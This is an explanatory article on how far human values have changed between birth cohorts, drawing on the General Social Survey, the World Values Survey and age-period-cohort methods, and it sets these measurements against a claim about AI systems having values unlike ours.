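# How far human values have moved between generations: surveys, historical records and the comparison with AI value errors

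## What does it mean for values to change between generations, and how is the change measured?

Human values change between generations when people born later differ, on average, from people born earlier in what they think is good, right or worth pursuing. The size of that change matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI), because some writers hold that AI systems with values unlike ours would only continue the way each generation departs from the values of the one before it. Judging that claim requires measuring the human change, and most of the measurements come from surveys that have repeatedly asked the public the same questions since the 1930s.

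### Values, attitudes and birth cohorts

A value is a lasting view of what is good, right or worth pursuing, which guides many particular judgements. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as interracial marriage. Someone who values equality will probably hold matching attitudes on pay, voting and marriage. *Normative value change across the human life cycle* (Dobewall, Tormos and Vauclair, 2017) summarises a widely used definition by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He defines values as broad beliefs about desirable ends or conduct that apply across situations and that each person ranks by importance. Few people reject either security or freedom outright, so a change in values usually means that one has become more important to people relative to the other.

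Most polls measure attitudes rather than values in this sense, and researchers infer values from the answers. The inference can be wrong because a change in values and a change in factual beliefs can lead to the same answer. A woman may come to accept same-sex marriage because she now cares more about individual freedom, or because she has the same values as before but no longer believes that such marriages harm children. Dobewall and colleagues also cite evidence that attitudes and values change differently over the life course, so a rapid change in an attitude is weak evidence that a value has changed equally fast.

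A birth cohort is the people born in the same span of years. Many researchers prefer the term to "generation", and *Age, Period, and Cohort Differences in Work Centrality and Work Values* (2018), an analysis of survey data from more than forty countries, explains why. The usual generational labels follow the history of the United States, while scholars of the Netherlands have divided the same century into "prewar", "silent", "protest", "lost" and "pragmatic" generations. The labels also group people born too far apart to have had the same experiences. Five-year cohorts are defined only by birth years, so they don't imply a shared history.

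A population's average view can change in two ways. In cohort replacement, older cohorts die and younger ones take their place. In within-cohort change, the same cohort gives different answers when asked again in later years. The sociologist Karl Mannheim wrote in the 1920s that each cohort keeps the imprint of its youth until death, and the demographer Norman Ryder took up the theme in 1965. According to *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019), Ryder's article appealed to so many social scientists because he saw that a society can change massively even if no individual in it does.

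### The records and their gaps

The General Social Survey (GSS) has interviewed adults in the United States since 1972. According to its documentation, it aimed for 1,500 people in most years until 1993, and for two samples of that size roughly every second year afterwards. Its great strength is that it repeats a core of questions in the same words. It covers only US households, so it excludes people in prisons and nursing homes. Until 2006 it also excluded anyone who could not be interviewed in English; since then it has offered Spanish as well. Apart from some panels between 2006 and 2020, it interviews new people each time, so the data track cohorts rather than individuals. Each cohort is a small part of a sample, which makes estimates for it less precise. With 1,500 respondents, chance alone can move a percentage by about 2.5 points either way; with 250 respondents from one cohort, it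 can do so by about 6.

The World Values Survey (WVS) favors breadth over depth. According to the European University Institute's guide *World Values Survey*, it has completed seven rounds in over 90 countries since 1981 with a common questionnaire. An eighth round began in January 2024, and the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page gives its planned span as 2024–2026. The WVS can show whether a trend in rich democracies also appears elsewhere. However, countries join and drop out between rounds, so a simple world average mixes changes in people's views with changes in which countries took part. The work-values study had a similar problem and excluded the years 2000 to 2004 from one analysis because only ten of its countries had data.

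Polls by the American firm Gallup go back further, to 1935, and the longest series on a single question span more than two generations. Most of Gallup's trend questions offer a simple choice such as "approve" or "disapprove", which doesn't measure how strongly people feel. In the early decades, its interviewers also chose respondents to fill quotas, and those samples included too few women, Black Americans and Southerners.

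Historians studying values before polls have only documents, such as laws, petitions, sermons, court records, letters and wills. These go back centuries, and historians can use them to date the end of a practice to the year. But they come mainly from people who could write or who held power, and they don't show what share of the population agreed. Without that share, researchers can't measure how much individuals differed from one another, so they can't put an eighteenth-century change on the same scale as a twentieth-century one.

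Even a well-run survey series can show change where none took place. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, lists some possible causes in the GSS. An earlier inventory found over 40 slight changes in the wording or context of questions. The response rate fell from 80 to 60 percent over the life of the survey. Until 1978, interviewers did not ask Black respondents some of the questions on race, so Hout starts those series in 1978.

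The way people answer has changed too. Nearly all General Social Survey (GSS) interviews took place face to face until the pandemic. The 2021 survey ran mainly on the web, and those of 2022 and 2024 mixed web, telephone and personal interviews. People may admit things on a web form that they would not tell an interviewer, so a change in survey method can look like a change in values. In *What's New in 2024*, the GSS asks users to state in their articles that differences between these three surveys and the earlier trend may come from the new methods. The 2022 and 2024 surveys offered the web form first to a random part of the sample and a personal interview first to the rest, which gives researchers some way to estimate the effect. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey*, a preprint, adds separate weights for web respondents and those who answered an interviewer,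 so that both groups match the same population totals.

Keeping a question's wording fixed doesn't fully solve the problem either, because words can change in meaning. Respondents can come to picture something different when asked the same question about "equal roles for women". Some people also give the answer they expect others to approve of, which is called social desirability bias. If the opposite answer becomes the approved one, the bias reverses too. Researchers have devised tests for concealed views, mostly on race.

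### Splitting a change into two parts

Suppose two cohorts of equal size, A and B, make up a population in year 1. By year 2, cohort A has died and a new cohort C of the same size has grown up.

| | Approve in year 1 | Approve in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort A (half the population in year 1) | 20% | |
| Cohort B (half the population in both years) | 40% | 50% |
| Cohort C (half the population in year 2) | | 70% |
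| Whole population | 30% | 60% |

Approval has risen by 30 points. Cohort B's approval rose by 10 points and it makes up half the population, so within-cohort change gives 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. In the other half, cohort C replaced cohort A, and its approval is 50 points higher, so replacement gives 0.5 × 50 = 25 points. Replacement therefore accounts for five sixths of the change, which would have happened even if nobody in cohort B had changed their mind.

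This calculation divides up the change but does not identify its causes. Whatever moved cohort B by 10 points between the two years may also have moved the young people of cohort C. If it moved them by the same amount, C would have stood at 60% without it. Replacement would then account for 0.5 × (60 − 20) = 20 points, and the events of the time for 10. The table is compatible with both this split and the original one.

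Unlike cohorts A, B and C, real cohorts lose members gradually and gain immigrants. The poor also tend to die earlier than the rich, so a real cohort B would not be quite the same set of people in year 2. Hout therefore analysed 283 GSS questions twice, once without adjustments and once adjusting for gender, race, education, immigration and region. The adjustments hardly changed the overall results but shrank the trends in racial attitudes.

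James Davis, who founded the GSS, called the differences between cohorts the "climate" of opinion and the changes within cohorts its "weather". His *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement* (2010) compares ageing to a line of climbers on a ladder, who each move up while the rungs stay in place, and cohort replacement to an escalator, on which people stand still while the steps rise. Ageing alone can't change a population's average unless the population itself gets older. The average age of his GSS respondents hardly moved between 1975 and 2008, while their average year of birth rose. Davis concluded from 178 GSS items that replacement was by far the strongest driver of change.

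### Why age, period and cohort effects will not come apart

Researchers usually want more than bookkeeping. They ask whether a difference is an age effect (due to how old people are), a period effect (due to when they are asked) or a cohort effect (due to when they were born). Here they run into an equation:

age = year of survey − year of birth

Someone aged 45 in 1995 was born in 1950. Any two of age, calendar year and birth year determine the third, so it is impossible to compare people who differ in only one of them.

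Say that approval changes by α points for each year of age, by π points for each calendar year, and by γ points for each later year of birth. Take any number ν you like. Fosse and Winship show that the following slopes fit the data exactly as well as the true ones:

α + ν, π − ν, γ + ν

The additions cancel because age minus survey year plus birth year is always zero. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) illustrates this with party loyalty in the United States. In its example, every calendar year moves everybody one point towards the Democrats, every year of age moves a person one point towards the Republicans, and each cohort is one point more Republican than the cohort born a year earlier. The three trends cancel out, so a survey would find no change, and no statistical method could distinguish this case from one in which all three trends were zero.

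Julia Rohrer, in *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* (2025), notes that the problem would remain even if researchers observed the whole population, and that it also affects studies that follow the same people over time. A single survey that compares young and old gives α − γ, the age effect minus the cohort effect, so a gap between them may mean that the young will change society or that they will adopt their parents' views as they age. Following one cohort over time gives α + π, the age and period effects combined. Comparing people of the same age in successive surveys gives π + γ, the period and cohort effects combined.

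Researchers can reliably estimate those sums from the data, as well as all departures from a straight line, such as a sudden jump in one year or a cohort that differs from its neighbours. They need an assumption from outside the data only to separate the individual slopes.

The simplest approach is to leave out age, period or cohort. Hout leaves out age. He reasons that an effect of age would show up as an interaction, meaning that the trend over time would differ between cohorts, and he found a clear interaction in only 25 of his 283 variables. This is a useful check for nonlinear effects of age, but it can't detect a steady change with age, which would look like a trend across periods and cohorts.

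A bolder assumption is that α is zero for adults, so that the other effects can then be estimated. It rests on the "formative years" hypothesis, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart made central to the study of value change, and which holds that people acquire their values in youth and then largely keep them. However, Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007), in *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, examined change within ageing cohorts and, according to Dobewall and colleagues, found reassessment most often among people of 60 and over. Dobewall and colleagues analysed over 275,000 answers from 26 countries in the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2015. They found that most cohorts came to care more about security, conformity and tradition as they aged, and less about novelty and independence. They read this as an effect of ageing, but they measured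 α + π, and events in those thirteen years, including a financial crisis, could have moved values in the same direction.

Davis's result has a similar weakness. He tested his method on a fact that can't change after youth, whether people had lived on a farm at 16. The within-cohort slope was practically zero, as it should be, while each later year of birth lowered the share who had lived on a farm by about half a percentage point. A near-zero slope is harder to interpret for attitudes, because ageing and the times may have had no effect, or their effects may have cancelled out.

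Other researchers leave the choice to a statistical model. The work-values study groups its survey years into five-year bands, which breaks the exact equation, and treats cohorts and periods as random departures from a common level. It finds no relevant differences between cohorts in work values. Critics of such models, including Andrew Bell and Kelvyn Jones, have shown with simulated data that the estimates can confuse one kind of effect with another. Defenders reply that the simulated trends were unrealistically straight. Fosse and Winship side with the critics, arguing that these models also select one of infinitely many equally good solutions, with little theoretical basis. The choice can change a study's conclusions, as in *Beyond age and generations* (2025), a study of personality traits, where results under weaker assumptions suggested that several supposed cohort differences were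 really period effects.

Fosse and Winship recommend stating a range instead of a single answer. Their method, bounding analysis, derives the range from explicit assumptions, which readers can see and reject. As a made-up example, suppose that each cohort's approval rises by 1 point a year (α + π = 1), and that approval among people of any given age rises by 1.5 points a year (π + γ = 1.5). If ageing never makes people more approving, α is zero or less, so the period slope must be at least 1 and the cohort slope at most 0.5. If we also assume that later cohorts are no less approving than earlier ones, the period slope must be between 1 and 1.5. *A Bounding Approach to Age–Period–Cohort Analysis* applies this method to worries about crime in Germany from 1994 to 2020. It finds a falling period trend by assuming only that such worries are unlikely to decrease between late adolescence and adulthood,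 but this assumption leaves the age and cohort effects undetermined.

*The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) raises a deeper objection, that cohort may not be a separate cause alongside age and period. A war or a civil rights movement may change the values of people aged 20 but not those of people aged 60. What we call a cohort effect would then be the same event affecting people differently depending on their age. The algebra supports this view, since one way to model a curved cohort trend is to use the square of (survey year − age), which contains the product of age and survey year when expanded.

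Measuring how far views moved avoids much of this problem. Researchers can calculate the total change between two surveys, and divide it into change within cohorts and change from younger cohorts replacing older ones, without any assumption about age, period or cohort effects. They need such assumptions to explain why views moved, or to treat a gap between young and old in a single survey as a measure of change.

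### Points, standard deviations and shares of variance

The simplest unit of change is the percentage point. If approval goes from 27% to 71%, it has risen by 44 points. But points don't compare well across questions. They can't be compared with a change on a ten-step scale, and the percentages they measure can't go below 0 or above 100.

To compare different questions, researchers divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ from one another on the same question. On a scale with many steps this is simple division. A yes-or-no question needs an extra idea. Picture everyone on a line that runs from the firmest opposition to the firmest support, with their positions following a normal distribution (the bell curve), and suppose that people say yes if they stand above a fixed threshold. When 27% say yes, the threshold must lie 0.61 standard deviations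 above the average person. When 71% say yes, it lies 0.55 below. The average has therefore moved by about 1.2 standard deviations. In symbols, with Φ⁻¹ for the function that turns a share into a position on the bell curve:

shift = Φ⁻¹(0.71) − Φ⁻¹(0.27) ≈ 0.55 + 0.61 ≈ 1.2

Put differently, the average person at the later date would have been more approving than about 88% of people at the earlier one.

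Hout uses a third unit, R, which is the correlation between respondents' actual answers, pooled over nearly half a century, and the answers predicted from their birth cohort and year of interview. The square of R is the share of variance that cohort and year explain. The median R over his 283 variables was 0.18, which gives a share of about 3%. A small share of variance is a poor reason to call a change small, because individuals differ so much at any one time that even a very large shift in the average explains only a modest part of who says what. The move from 27% to 71%, with equally many people interviewed at each date, would itself account for only 19% of the variance. The same move can also be reported as 1.2 standard deviations.

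Converting percentages to standard deviations requires assumptions that two percentages can't test. One is that the spread of views stayed the same. If it had doubled by the later date, 27% and 71% would imply a shift of 1.7 of the original standard deviations. Another is that views follow a bell curve, which may also be wrong. If most people have no firm view and sit close to the threshold, a small shift in views can turn a large minority into a large majority. If they form two hostile camps with nobody in between, the same 44-point rise means that many people, or their successors, crossed the wide gap between the camps.

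The formula also treats the threshold for answering yes as fixed. If people become more willing to say yes to an interviewer but their views stay the same, the result will still show a shift in views.

The method is least reliable near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% counts as a quarter of a standard deviation, while a rise from 89% to 99% counts as 1.1. This difference may be right, because the last people to oppose something tend to be the most firmly opposed. But it also means that a few careless or insincere answers near either extreme can add or remove half a standard deviation.

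## How far have values moved across birth cohorts around the world?

In 1970, Ronald Inglehart surveyed six West European countries and found that older and younger people wanted very different things from politics. He predicted that the priorities of the young would spread as older cohorts died. Researchers have since tested that prediction in Western Europe and, through the World Values Survey (WVS), in most other regions.

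### Scarcity and security in youth

In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, Inglehart (2008) bases his theory of value change on two hypotheses. Under the scarcity hypothesis, people give most weight to their most pressing needs. Nearly everyone wants freedom, but people who fear hunger or violence put food and safety first. Under the socialisation hypothesis, his version of the "formative years" hypothesis, the conditions of people's youth largely fix these priorities for life. Together, the hypotheses predict that a society's values start to change only fifteen or twenty years after it becomes rich, when the first cohort raised in prosperity reaches adulthood, because adults who grew up poor keep their old priorities.

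To test this, Inglehart asked people which goals their country should put first. The shortest version of his question offers four goals, from which respondents name a first and a second choice. Two are "materialist" because they concern physical and economic security: maintaining order and fighting rising prices. The other two, protecting freedom of speech and giving people more say in government decisions, are "postmaterialist". People who choose both materialist goals count as materialists, those who choose both postmaterialist goals as postmaterialists, and everyone else as mixed.

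Because respondents must rank goals that most of them would approve of, the question comes closer to measuring values than most polls do. But it relies heavily on four short phrases. Early critics argued that worries about order and worries about prices are separate. Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, accepts that a statistical analysis can separate them, but replies that people who prioritize one also tend to prioritize the other.

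In 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, while postmaterialists were slightly more numerous among those under 25. The ratio for the older group is imprecise because so few of them were postmaterialists, and Inglehart's 2008 article also gives 21 to 1 for the oldest cohort in the early 1970s.

### What the cohort lines show

Inglehart followed each birth cohort through surveys taken almost every year from 1970 to 1997, and again in 1999 and 2006, to see whether young people kept their priorities as they aged. He pooled responses from Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands to get enough respondents. For each cohort, he subtracted the percentage of materialists from the percentage of postmaterialists. If people became more materialist with age, this difference would fall as each cohort grew older.

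The lines dipped when inflation rose, as expected given that one of the four goals is fighting rising prices, but they recovered afterwards. Most cohorts ended slightly more postmaterialist than they had begun. The three oldest cohorts died out and three younger ones replaced them. The six countries went from four materialists for every postmaterialist in the early 1970s to slightly more postmaterialists than materialists by 2006. The United States moved even further, from three materialists for every postmaterialist to two postmaterialists for every materialist.

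Inglehart sees "no evidence whatever of life-cycle effects" in these lines. That claim is too strong, because ageing could have made people more materialist while conditions in those years made them less so. Inglehart assumes that good and bad years cancel out in the long run. This is reasonable for inflation, which rises and falls, but less so for living standards, which rose for much of the period.

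*Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, an article in a Spanish sociology journal, disputes Inglehart's view that changes within cohorts were temporary disturbances around a process driven by generational replacement. It applies time-series methods to a longer run of surveys than he used and finds significant change within each generation. It argues that Western Europeans kept learning postmaterialist values as adults, in a systematic trend linked to the continent's growing prosperity.

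Both sides agree that Western Europe became more postmaterialist, but they disagree about how much of the change came from adults changing their minds. By 2006, all four cohorts born after the Second World War were about equally postmaterialist, and the gap between the oldest and youngest cohorts was less than half its 1970 size. If values change mainly because younger cohorts replace older ones, the shift will end when the last pre-war cohorts die, unless young people again grow up more secure than their parents. If adults keep changing their minds, the shift can continue without any gap between cohorts, or reverse in hard times.

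Specific attitudes also differed greatly by age. In 1981, 75% of people aged 65 and over in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands said that homosexuality was never justifiable, compared with 34% of those aged 18 to 24. On the bell-curve assumption, these groups were about 1.1 standard deviations apart. Over the next 25 years, the share of all adults in these countries who held this view fell from 44% to 21%, a shift of about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is smaller than the gap between the two age groups in 1981.

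The gap between cohorts depends heavily on where people live. Inglehart found large gaps in rich societies on a broader set of "self-expression" values, including tolerance, trust and support for gender equality. In low-income societies without much economic growth over the previous five decades, young and old were about equally likely to hold traditional values. This fits his theory, since the young there had not grown up any more secure than their parents. Replacing the old with the young would therefore have changed values very little in those countries.

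### Welzel's index of emancipative values

The political scientist Christian Welzel, a former president of the WVS Association, uses a broader measure than Inglehart's four goals. He calls support for individual freedom and equality, as against obedience to the group, "emancipative values". Welzel (2021), in *Why the Future is Democratic*, combines twelve items in four parts:

| Part | What the survey asks | Answers that raise the score |
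|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Which qualities children should learn at home | Naming independence, naming imagination, not naming obedience |
| Equality | Whether men have more right to scarce jobs, make better political leaders, and need a university education more | Disagreeing with each |
| Choice | Whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable | A higher number on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always) |
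| Voice | Which goals the country should put first | Free speech, more say in government, more say at work and in the community |

Welzel converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most emancipative, then averages the answers within each part and averages the four parts. The voice part reuses Inglehart's postmaterialist goals. Someone who names free speech and more say in government as their top two goals scores 1 on that question. Someone who names only one of them scores 0.66 if it is their first choice and 0.33 if it is their second.

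Each question in the first three parts makes up a twelfth of the total, so if everyone in a country moved from one extreme to the other on one of these questions, the country's score would rise by 0.083. In countries that the WVS has surveyed more than once, Welzel puts the average rise at 0.002 a year, or 0.02 a decade. The ten-year rise is equivalent to about a quarter of the population moving from one extreme to the other on one of these questions.

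The index may not measure the same thing everywhere. In *Freedom Rising*, Welzel tests how closely the index's four parts go together in each of ten "culture zones". His statistic is near 1 when a part closely follows what the four have in common and near 0 when it hardly does. For gender equality, the statistic is between 0.66 and 0.73 in the Western zones but only 0.27 in the "Indic East", which runs from Pakistan to the Philippines. Supporting gender equality there is only a weak sign that a person holds the other emancipative values, so similar totals can reflect quite different sets of views.

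### Rising scores or rising projections?

Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2022), in *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic*, report that emancipative values rose in all ten culture zones between 1960 and 2019, though at different speeds. The World Values Survey only began in 1981, and many countries joined much later, so Welzel and his colleagues fill in the missing years by projecting back from differences between cohorts in later surveys.

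The method works as follows. Welzel takes the average score of people born in a given year and assigns it to the year in which they were 35. Swedes born in 1960, for example, stand in for all of Sweden in 1995. He then lowers the score, on the assumption that cohorts become a little more emancipative as time passes. If S is a cohort's score in the survey, its projected score is:

S − 0.002 × (age − 35) × S/0.60

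The last fraction makes the correction larger in more emancipative countries; 0.60 is the Western average.

*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), a reply by critics, objects that this procedure would show a rise whatever people had answered. This is true for countries where the cohorts don't differ. Suppose that people aged 35 and people aged 65 both score 0.30 in a 2015 survey. The younger group gives the country a score of 0.30 for 2015, and the older group gives it a score for 1985 of 0.30 − 0.002 × 30 × 0.5 = 0.27. The projection therefore shows a rise of 0.03 over thirty years. But the critics overstate their case, because the projection would still show a fall if young people were less emancipative than old people by a large enough margin.

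Welzel describes the 0.002 as the average annual increase in countries with repeated surveys. If he means the increase in whole populations, the figure already includes the effect of younger cohorts replacing older ones, so the projection counts that effect twice.

Welzel defends his estimates by noting that they correlate at 0.95 with 446 actual survey results. But most of this agreement could come from lasting differences between countries. Sweden scores high and Pakistan scores low in any year, so estimates that rank countries correctly will correlate strongly with the real scores even if they get the trends wrong. The critics also find it odd that the projections show Iranians becoming more emancipative in the first decade of the Islamic Republic, and Rwandans during the civil war and genocide of the 1990s. Such shifts are possible, but no survey from the time supports them.

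The critics then turn to the surveys themselves. They take 29 countries that the American organisation Freedom House did not rate as "free" in 1995, and compare each country's first survey since 1990 with its latest, at least fifteen years later. The average score went from 0.35 to 0.36. Sorting their figures by Welzel's culture zones, with Montenegro placed beside Serbia, gives these changes:

| Culture zone | Countries | Average change | Lowest and highest change |
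|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 | +0.06 | +0.01 (Mexico, Peru), +0.14 (Colombia) |
| Sinic East | 2 | +0.03 | −0.02 (China), +0.07 (Vietnam) |
| Orthodox East | 10 | +0.01 | −0.09 (Kyrgyzstan), +0.05 (Ukraine) |
| Islamic East | 4 | 0.00 | −0.06 (Egypt), +0.04 (Jordan) |
| Indic East | 6 | 0.00 | −0.09 (Bangladesh), +0.05 (Singapore) |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2 | −0.01 | −0.03 (Nigeria), +0.01 (Zimbabwe) |

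Latin America's average rose by roughly 0.02 or 0.03 a decade, mostly because of Colombia and Brazil. Elsewhere the averages hardly moved, although some countries rose or fell noticeably. Some zones include so few countries that the table is weak evidence about, for example, Africa as a whole. The critics did find an increase in countries that were already free in 1995.

Welzel and colleagues respond with a chart of population-weighted averages from 1990 to 2019, in which scores rise in both democracies and autocracies, though more steeply in democracies. They classify regimes differently from the critics and smooth the data over five years, which may explain part of the disagreement. The critics' averages for countries not classed as free stay flat with or without India and China, which dominate that group. There is good evidence that scores have risen in established democracies since 1990,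 but only weak evidence of a general rise elsewhere. The projections for the decades before the first surveys result mostly from their assumptions.

### Countries moving apart

If some countries change and others don't, the differences between them grow. In a 2024 study, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev measured these differences using the answers of 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in at least two rounds of the WVS between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds. For each question and round, they calculated every country's average answer and then the standard deviation of those averages, which rises as countries move apart.

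Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The standard deviation between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The seven questions on which countries diverged most were all closely related to Welzel's emancipative values. On these questions, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more emancipative, while those in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

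The percentages probably exaggerate the divergence, because the early rounds covered few countries. One of the study's comparisons had 11 countries in the first round and 52 in the last, and a more varied group will differ more even if nobody's values change. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated their overall test with 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Across all 40 questions, the typical distance between a country and the global median, on scales from 0 to 1, was about 0.01 greater in the 2000s than in the 1990s. It did not grow significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. The divergence was therefore small on average and concentrated in a few moral questions.

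Neighbouring countries also grew more alike over the period, so geographical closeness became a better predictor of similar values. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, found the same in Europe, where members of the European Union converged on emancipative values while the gap between them and their eastern neighbours widened. Welzel has therefore reported a growing divide as well as the general rise.

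Wealth explains some of this pattern. Among European countries, the richer ones had values further from the global median, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant link of this kind in Asia or Africa. In a press release about the WVS's latest map of cultures, published by the German science news service idw, Welzel says that people's descendants become more secular as a population grows wealthier and better educated. Yet the release lists Qatar, one of the world's richest countries, with Egypt and Morocco among the countries where traditional and survival values rank high. Inglehart argued that in Kuwait, a similar case, incomes are so unequal and government so ineffective that many people did not grow up taking survival for granted. This may be true, but the theory is testable only if researchers measure felt security separately, because otherwise they can explain any exception by a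 lack of it.

Some values outside the West have changed in ways that Welzel's index doesn't measure. In Hong Kong, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality for children rose from 19% in 2000 to 52% in 2021, while in Canada it fell from 53% to 47%. Hong Kong's change comes to about 0.9 standard deviations, but the index leaves responsibility out. It measures only whether a country is moving from obedience towards individual freedom, so a flat score doesn't rule out other changes.

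In these surveys, rich Western countries moved a long way towards freedom and tolerance on a group of related questions, and much of Latin America followed to a lesser degree. Most of the world's people live in countries where the average changed little or in no consistent direction, so there was no common worldwide move towards these values. These figures end with the seventh round of the WVS and do not include the eighth.

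### Forty years of change against the distance between countries

Australia and Pakistan show how much countries can move apart. In their first WVS surveys, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis said that obedience was an important quality for children to learn. In their latest, the figure was 18% in Australia and 49% in Pakistan. Respondents could choose no more than five qualities from a list, so these figures show what people put first rather than whether they approve of obedience at all. Australians had been slightly keener on obedience than Pakistanis, and are now much less so. (The emphasis on obedience had already been falling in some Western countries long before the WVS began.)

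The same surveys make it possible to compare change over time with differences between countries today:

| Question | How far one country moved | Distance between two countries in the latest surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important for children | Australia: 21 points down | Australia and Pakistan: 31 points |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia: 0.29 up | Australia and Pakistan: 0.59 |
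| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada, from 2000: 0.25 up | Canada and Hong Kong: 0.30 |

Australia's views on obedience changed by about 0.6 standard deviations, while its gap with Pakistan today is about 0.9. On divorce, the change in Australia was half as large as its current gap with Pakistan. Acceptance of homosexuality in Hong Kong rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in about twenty years but is still below Canada's level in 2000. These are individual examples, and Australia and Pakistan differ especially sharply, so the gaps between other pairs of countries would often be smaller.

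The contrast is even larger on Inglehart's question. Over 35 years, Western Europe went from four materialists per postmaterialist to slightly fewer than one. In his 2008 article, Pakistan had 55 materialists per postmaterialist, and Sweden had five postmaterialists per materialist. Pakistan's population as a whole was more materialist than the oldest West Europeans had been in 1970.

Welzel's index allows a rougher comparison across many countries. The Western average of 0.60 is 0.24 above the latest average of the critics' 29 countries. At the average pace of 0.002 a year, a rise of that size would take 120 years. Some Western countries have moved faster, led by the Scandinavian ones, but on most of these measures values differ more between parts of the world today than they have changed within one country over the past forty years.

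## Which attitudes have moved most, and which have hardly moved?

A fair way to judge how much a typical attitude has moved is to take every question that a survey has repeated for long enough, whether or not the answers changed. Michael Hout did this for the United States with the General Social Survey (GSS). Accounts of changing values usually rely instead on a few striking cases, such as same-sex marriage, which are a poor guide to the typical attitude because they are famous for how far opinion moved.

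### Measuring change in 283 variables

Hout took the GSS questions that interviewers had asked at least four times over at least twenty years, up to 2018. He left out questions about relatives and combined some of the others into scales, which gave him 283 variables. Of these, 224 measure opinions or attitudes, and nearly all the rest measure behaviour, circumstances or identity. For each one he fitted a regression of this form:

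answer = constant + effect of survey year + effect of birth cohort + remainder

Each year and each cohort has its own effect, so the trend need not follow a straight line. The data covered 32 surveys but 118 birth years. Because more categories will explain more of the variance by chance, Hout merged the birth years into 32 cohorts to make the comparison fair.

He measured R, whose square is the share of variance that year and cohort explain together. He also measured how much each adds to a model that already contains the other. The last two columns below give these additions on the same scale as R.

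| Attitude | Rank out of 283 | R | Share of variance | Added by cohort | Added by year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay marriage | 5 | 0.40 | 16% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Civil liberties for an atheist | 9 | 0.36 | 13% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Legalising marijuana | 11 | 0.35 | 12% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Confidence in the press | 40 | 0.27 | 7% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Abortion (six questions) | 237 | 0.12 | 1.4% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
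| Government action to reduce inequality | 238 | 0.12 | 1.4% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gun permits | 251 | 0.11 | 1.2% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Whether success comes from luck or hard work | 282 | 0.06 | 0.4% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The median R was 0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variance. A quarter of the variables had an R of 0.21 or more, and a quarter had 0.13 or less. Attitudes toward gay marriage ranked highest, with about five times the typical share of variance.

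Birth cohort added more explanatory power than survey year in 195 of the 283 variables. But for attitudes to gay marriage, the two together explain 16% of the variance, and each adds only about 5% beyond what the other explains. The remaining 5% or so could be due to either, because later surveys also include later cohorts.

### The issues that hardly moved

The four highest-ranked variables were being retired, having ever married, reading a newspaper and using a computer, none of which is an attitude. The highest-ranked attitudes concerned homosexuality, free speech for unpopular groups, marijuana, gender roles and race.

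Attitudes on many of the issues that American politicians fight over changed much less. These included abortion and gun permits, two questions on help for the poor (ranked 167th and 229th), and three on health care (ranked between 149th and 227th). None of the biggest changes concerned economic inequality, although inequality itself grew over the period. General happiness and belief in life after death hardly changed.

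A low R means the average stayed in place, but groups may still have moved in opposite directions. Hout's *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018* (2020) gives the example of confidence in the executive branch. When the presidency changes party, Democrats and Republicans reverse their positions and the average barely shifts. The correlation between Americans' party loyalties and their political views also rose, from 0.21 in the 1970s to 0.51 in recent years. Disagreement about abortion could therefore have grown despite its low rank.

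### Why R is not the distance a population moved

Hout's model leaves out age, so its estimates for cohort and year both include any effect of ageing. If people become less approving as they age, ageing makes the differences between cohorts look larger and hides some of the change within them.

Retirement ranks first, with an R of 0.59, because people retire as they get older. Its R would be high even if retirement habits had never changed. Hout's 2020 report set retirement and marriage aside for this reason. He found no attitude for which ignoring age was much of a problem, but his check for age effects would miss a steady one. For example, the number of sexual partners passes the check in the later article, although the 2020 report describes a modest life-cycle pattern in it. Ageing may therefore explain some of the 195 cases in which cohort outweighed year.

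R also understates the gap between the first survey and the last, because it pools the variance over all the years between. Suppose approval of something rises steadily from 35% to 65% and each survey has the same number of respondents. The year explains 9% of the variance if we pool only the first and last surveys, but about 3% if we pool all 32, because most people answered when approval was near the middle of its range.

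So 3% of the variance, the figure for a typical GSS item, could reflect a 30-point change. It doesn't show that the typical item moved that much, because R also includes differences between older and younger people in the same survey, which can be large even when the population average changes little.

Attitudes to marijuana and to free speech for atheists have almost the same R, but the percentages changed much more for marijuana. Support for legalising it rose from 20% in 1973 to 67% in 2018, or about 1.3 standard deviations on the bell-curve assumption. According to a research brief in the UCLA Anderson Review, the share who would let an atheist speak against religion in their community rose from 62% in 1972 to 80% in 2016, or about 0.5 standard deviations. The comparison is rough, since Hout's atheist scale also covers library books and college teaching, but it shows that R can't replace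 the percentages.

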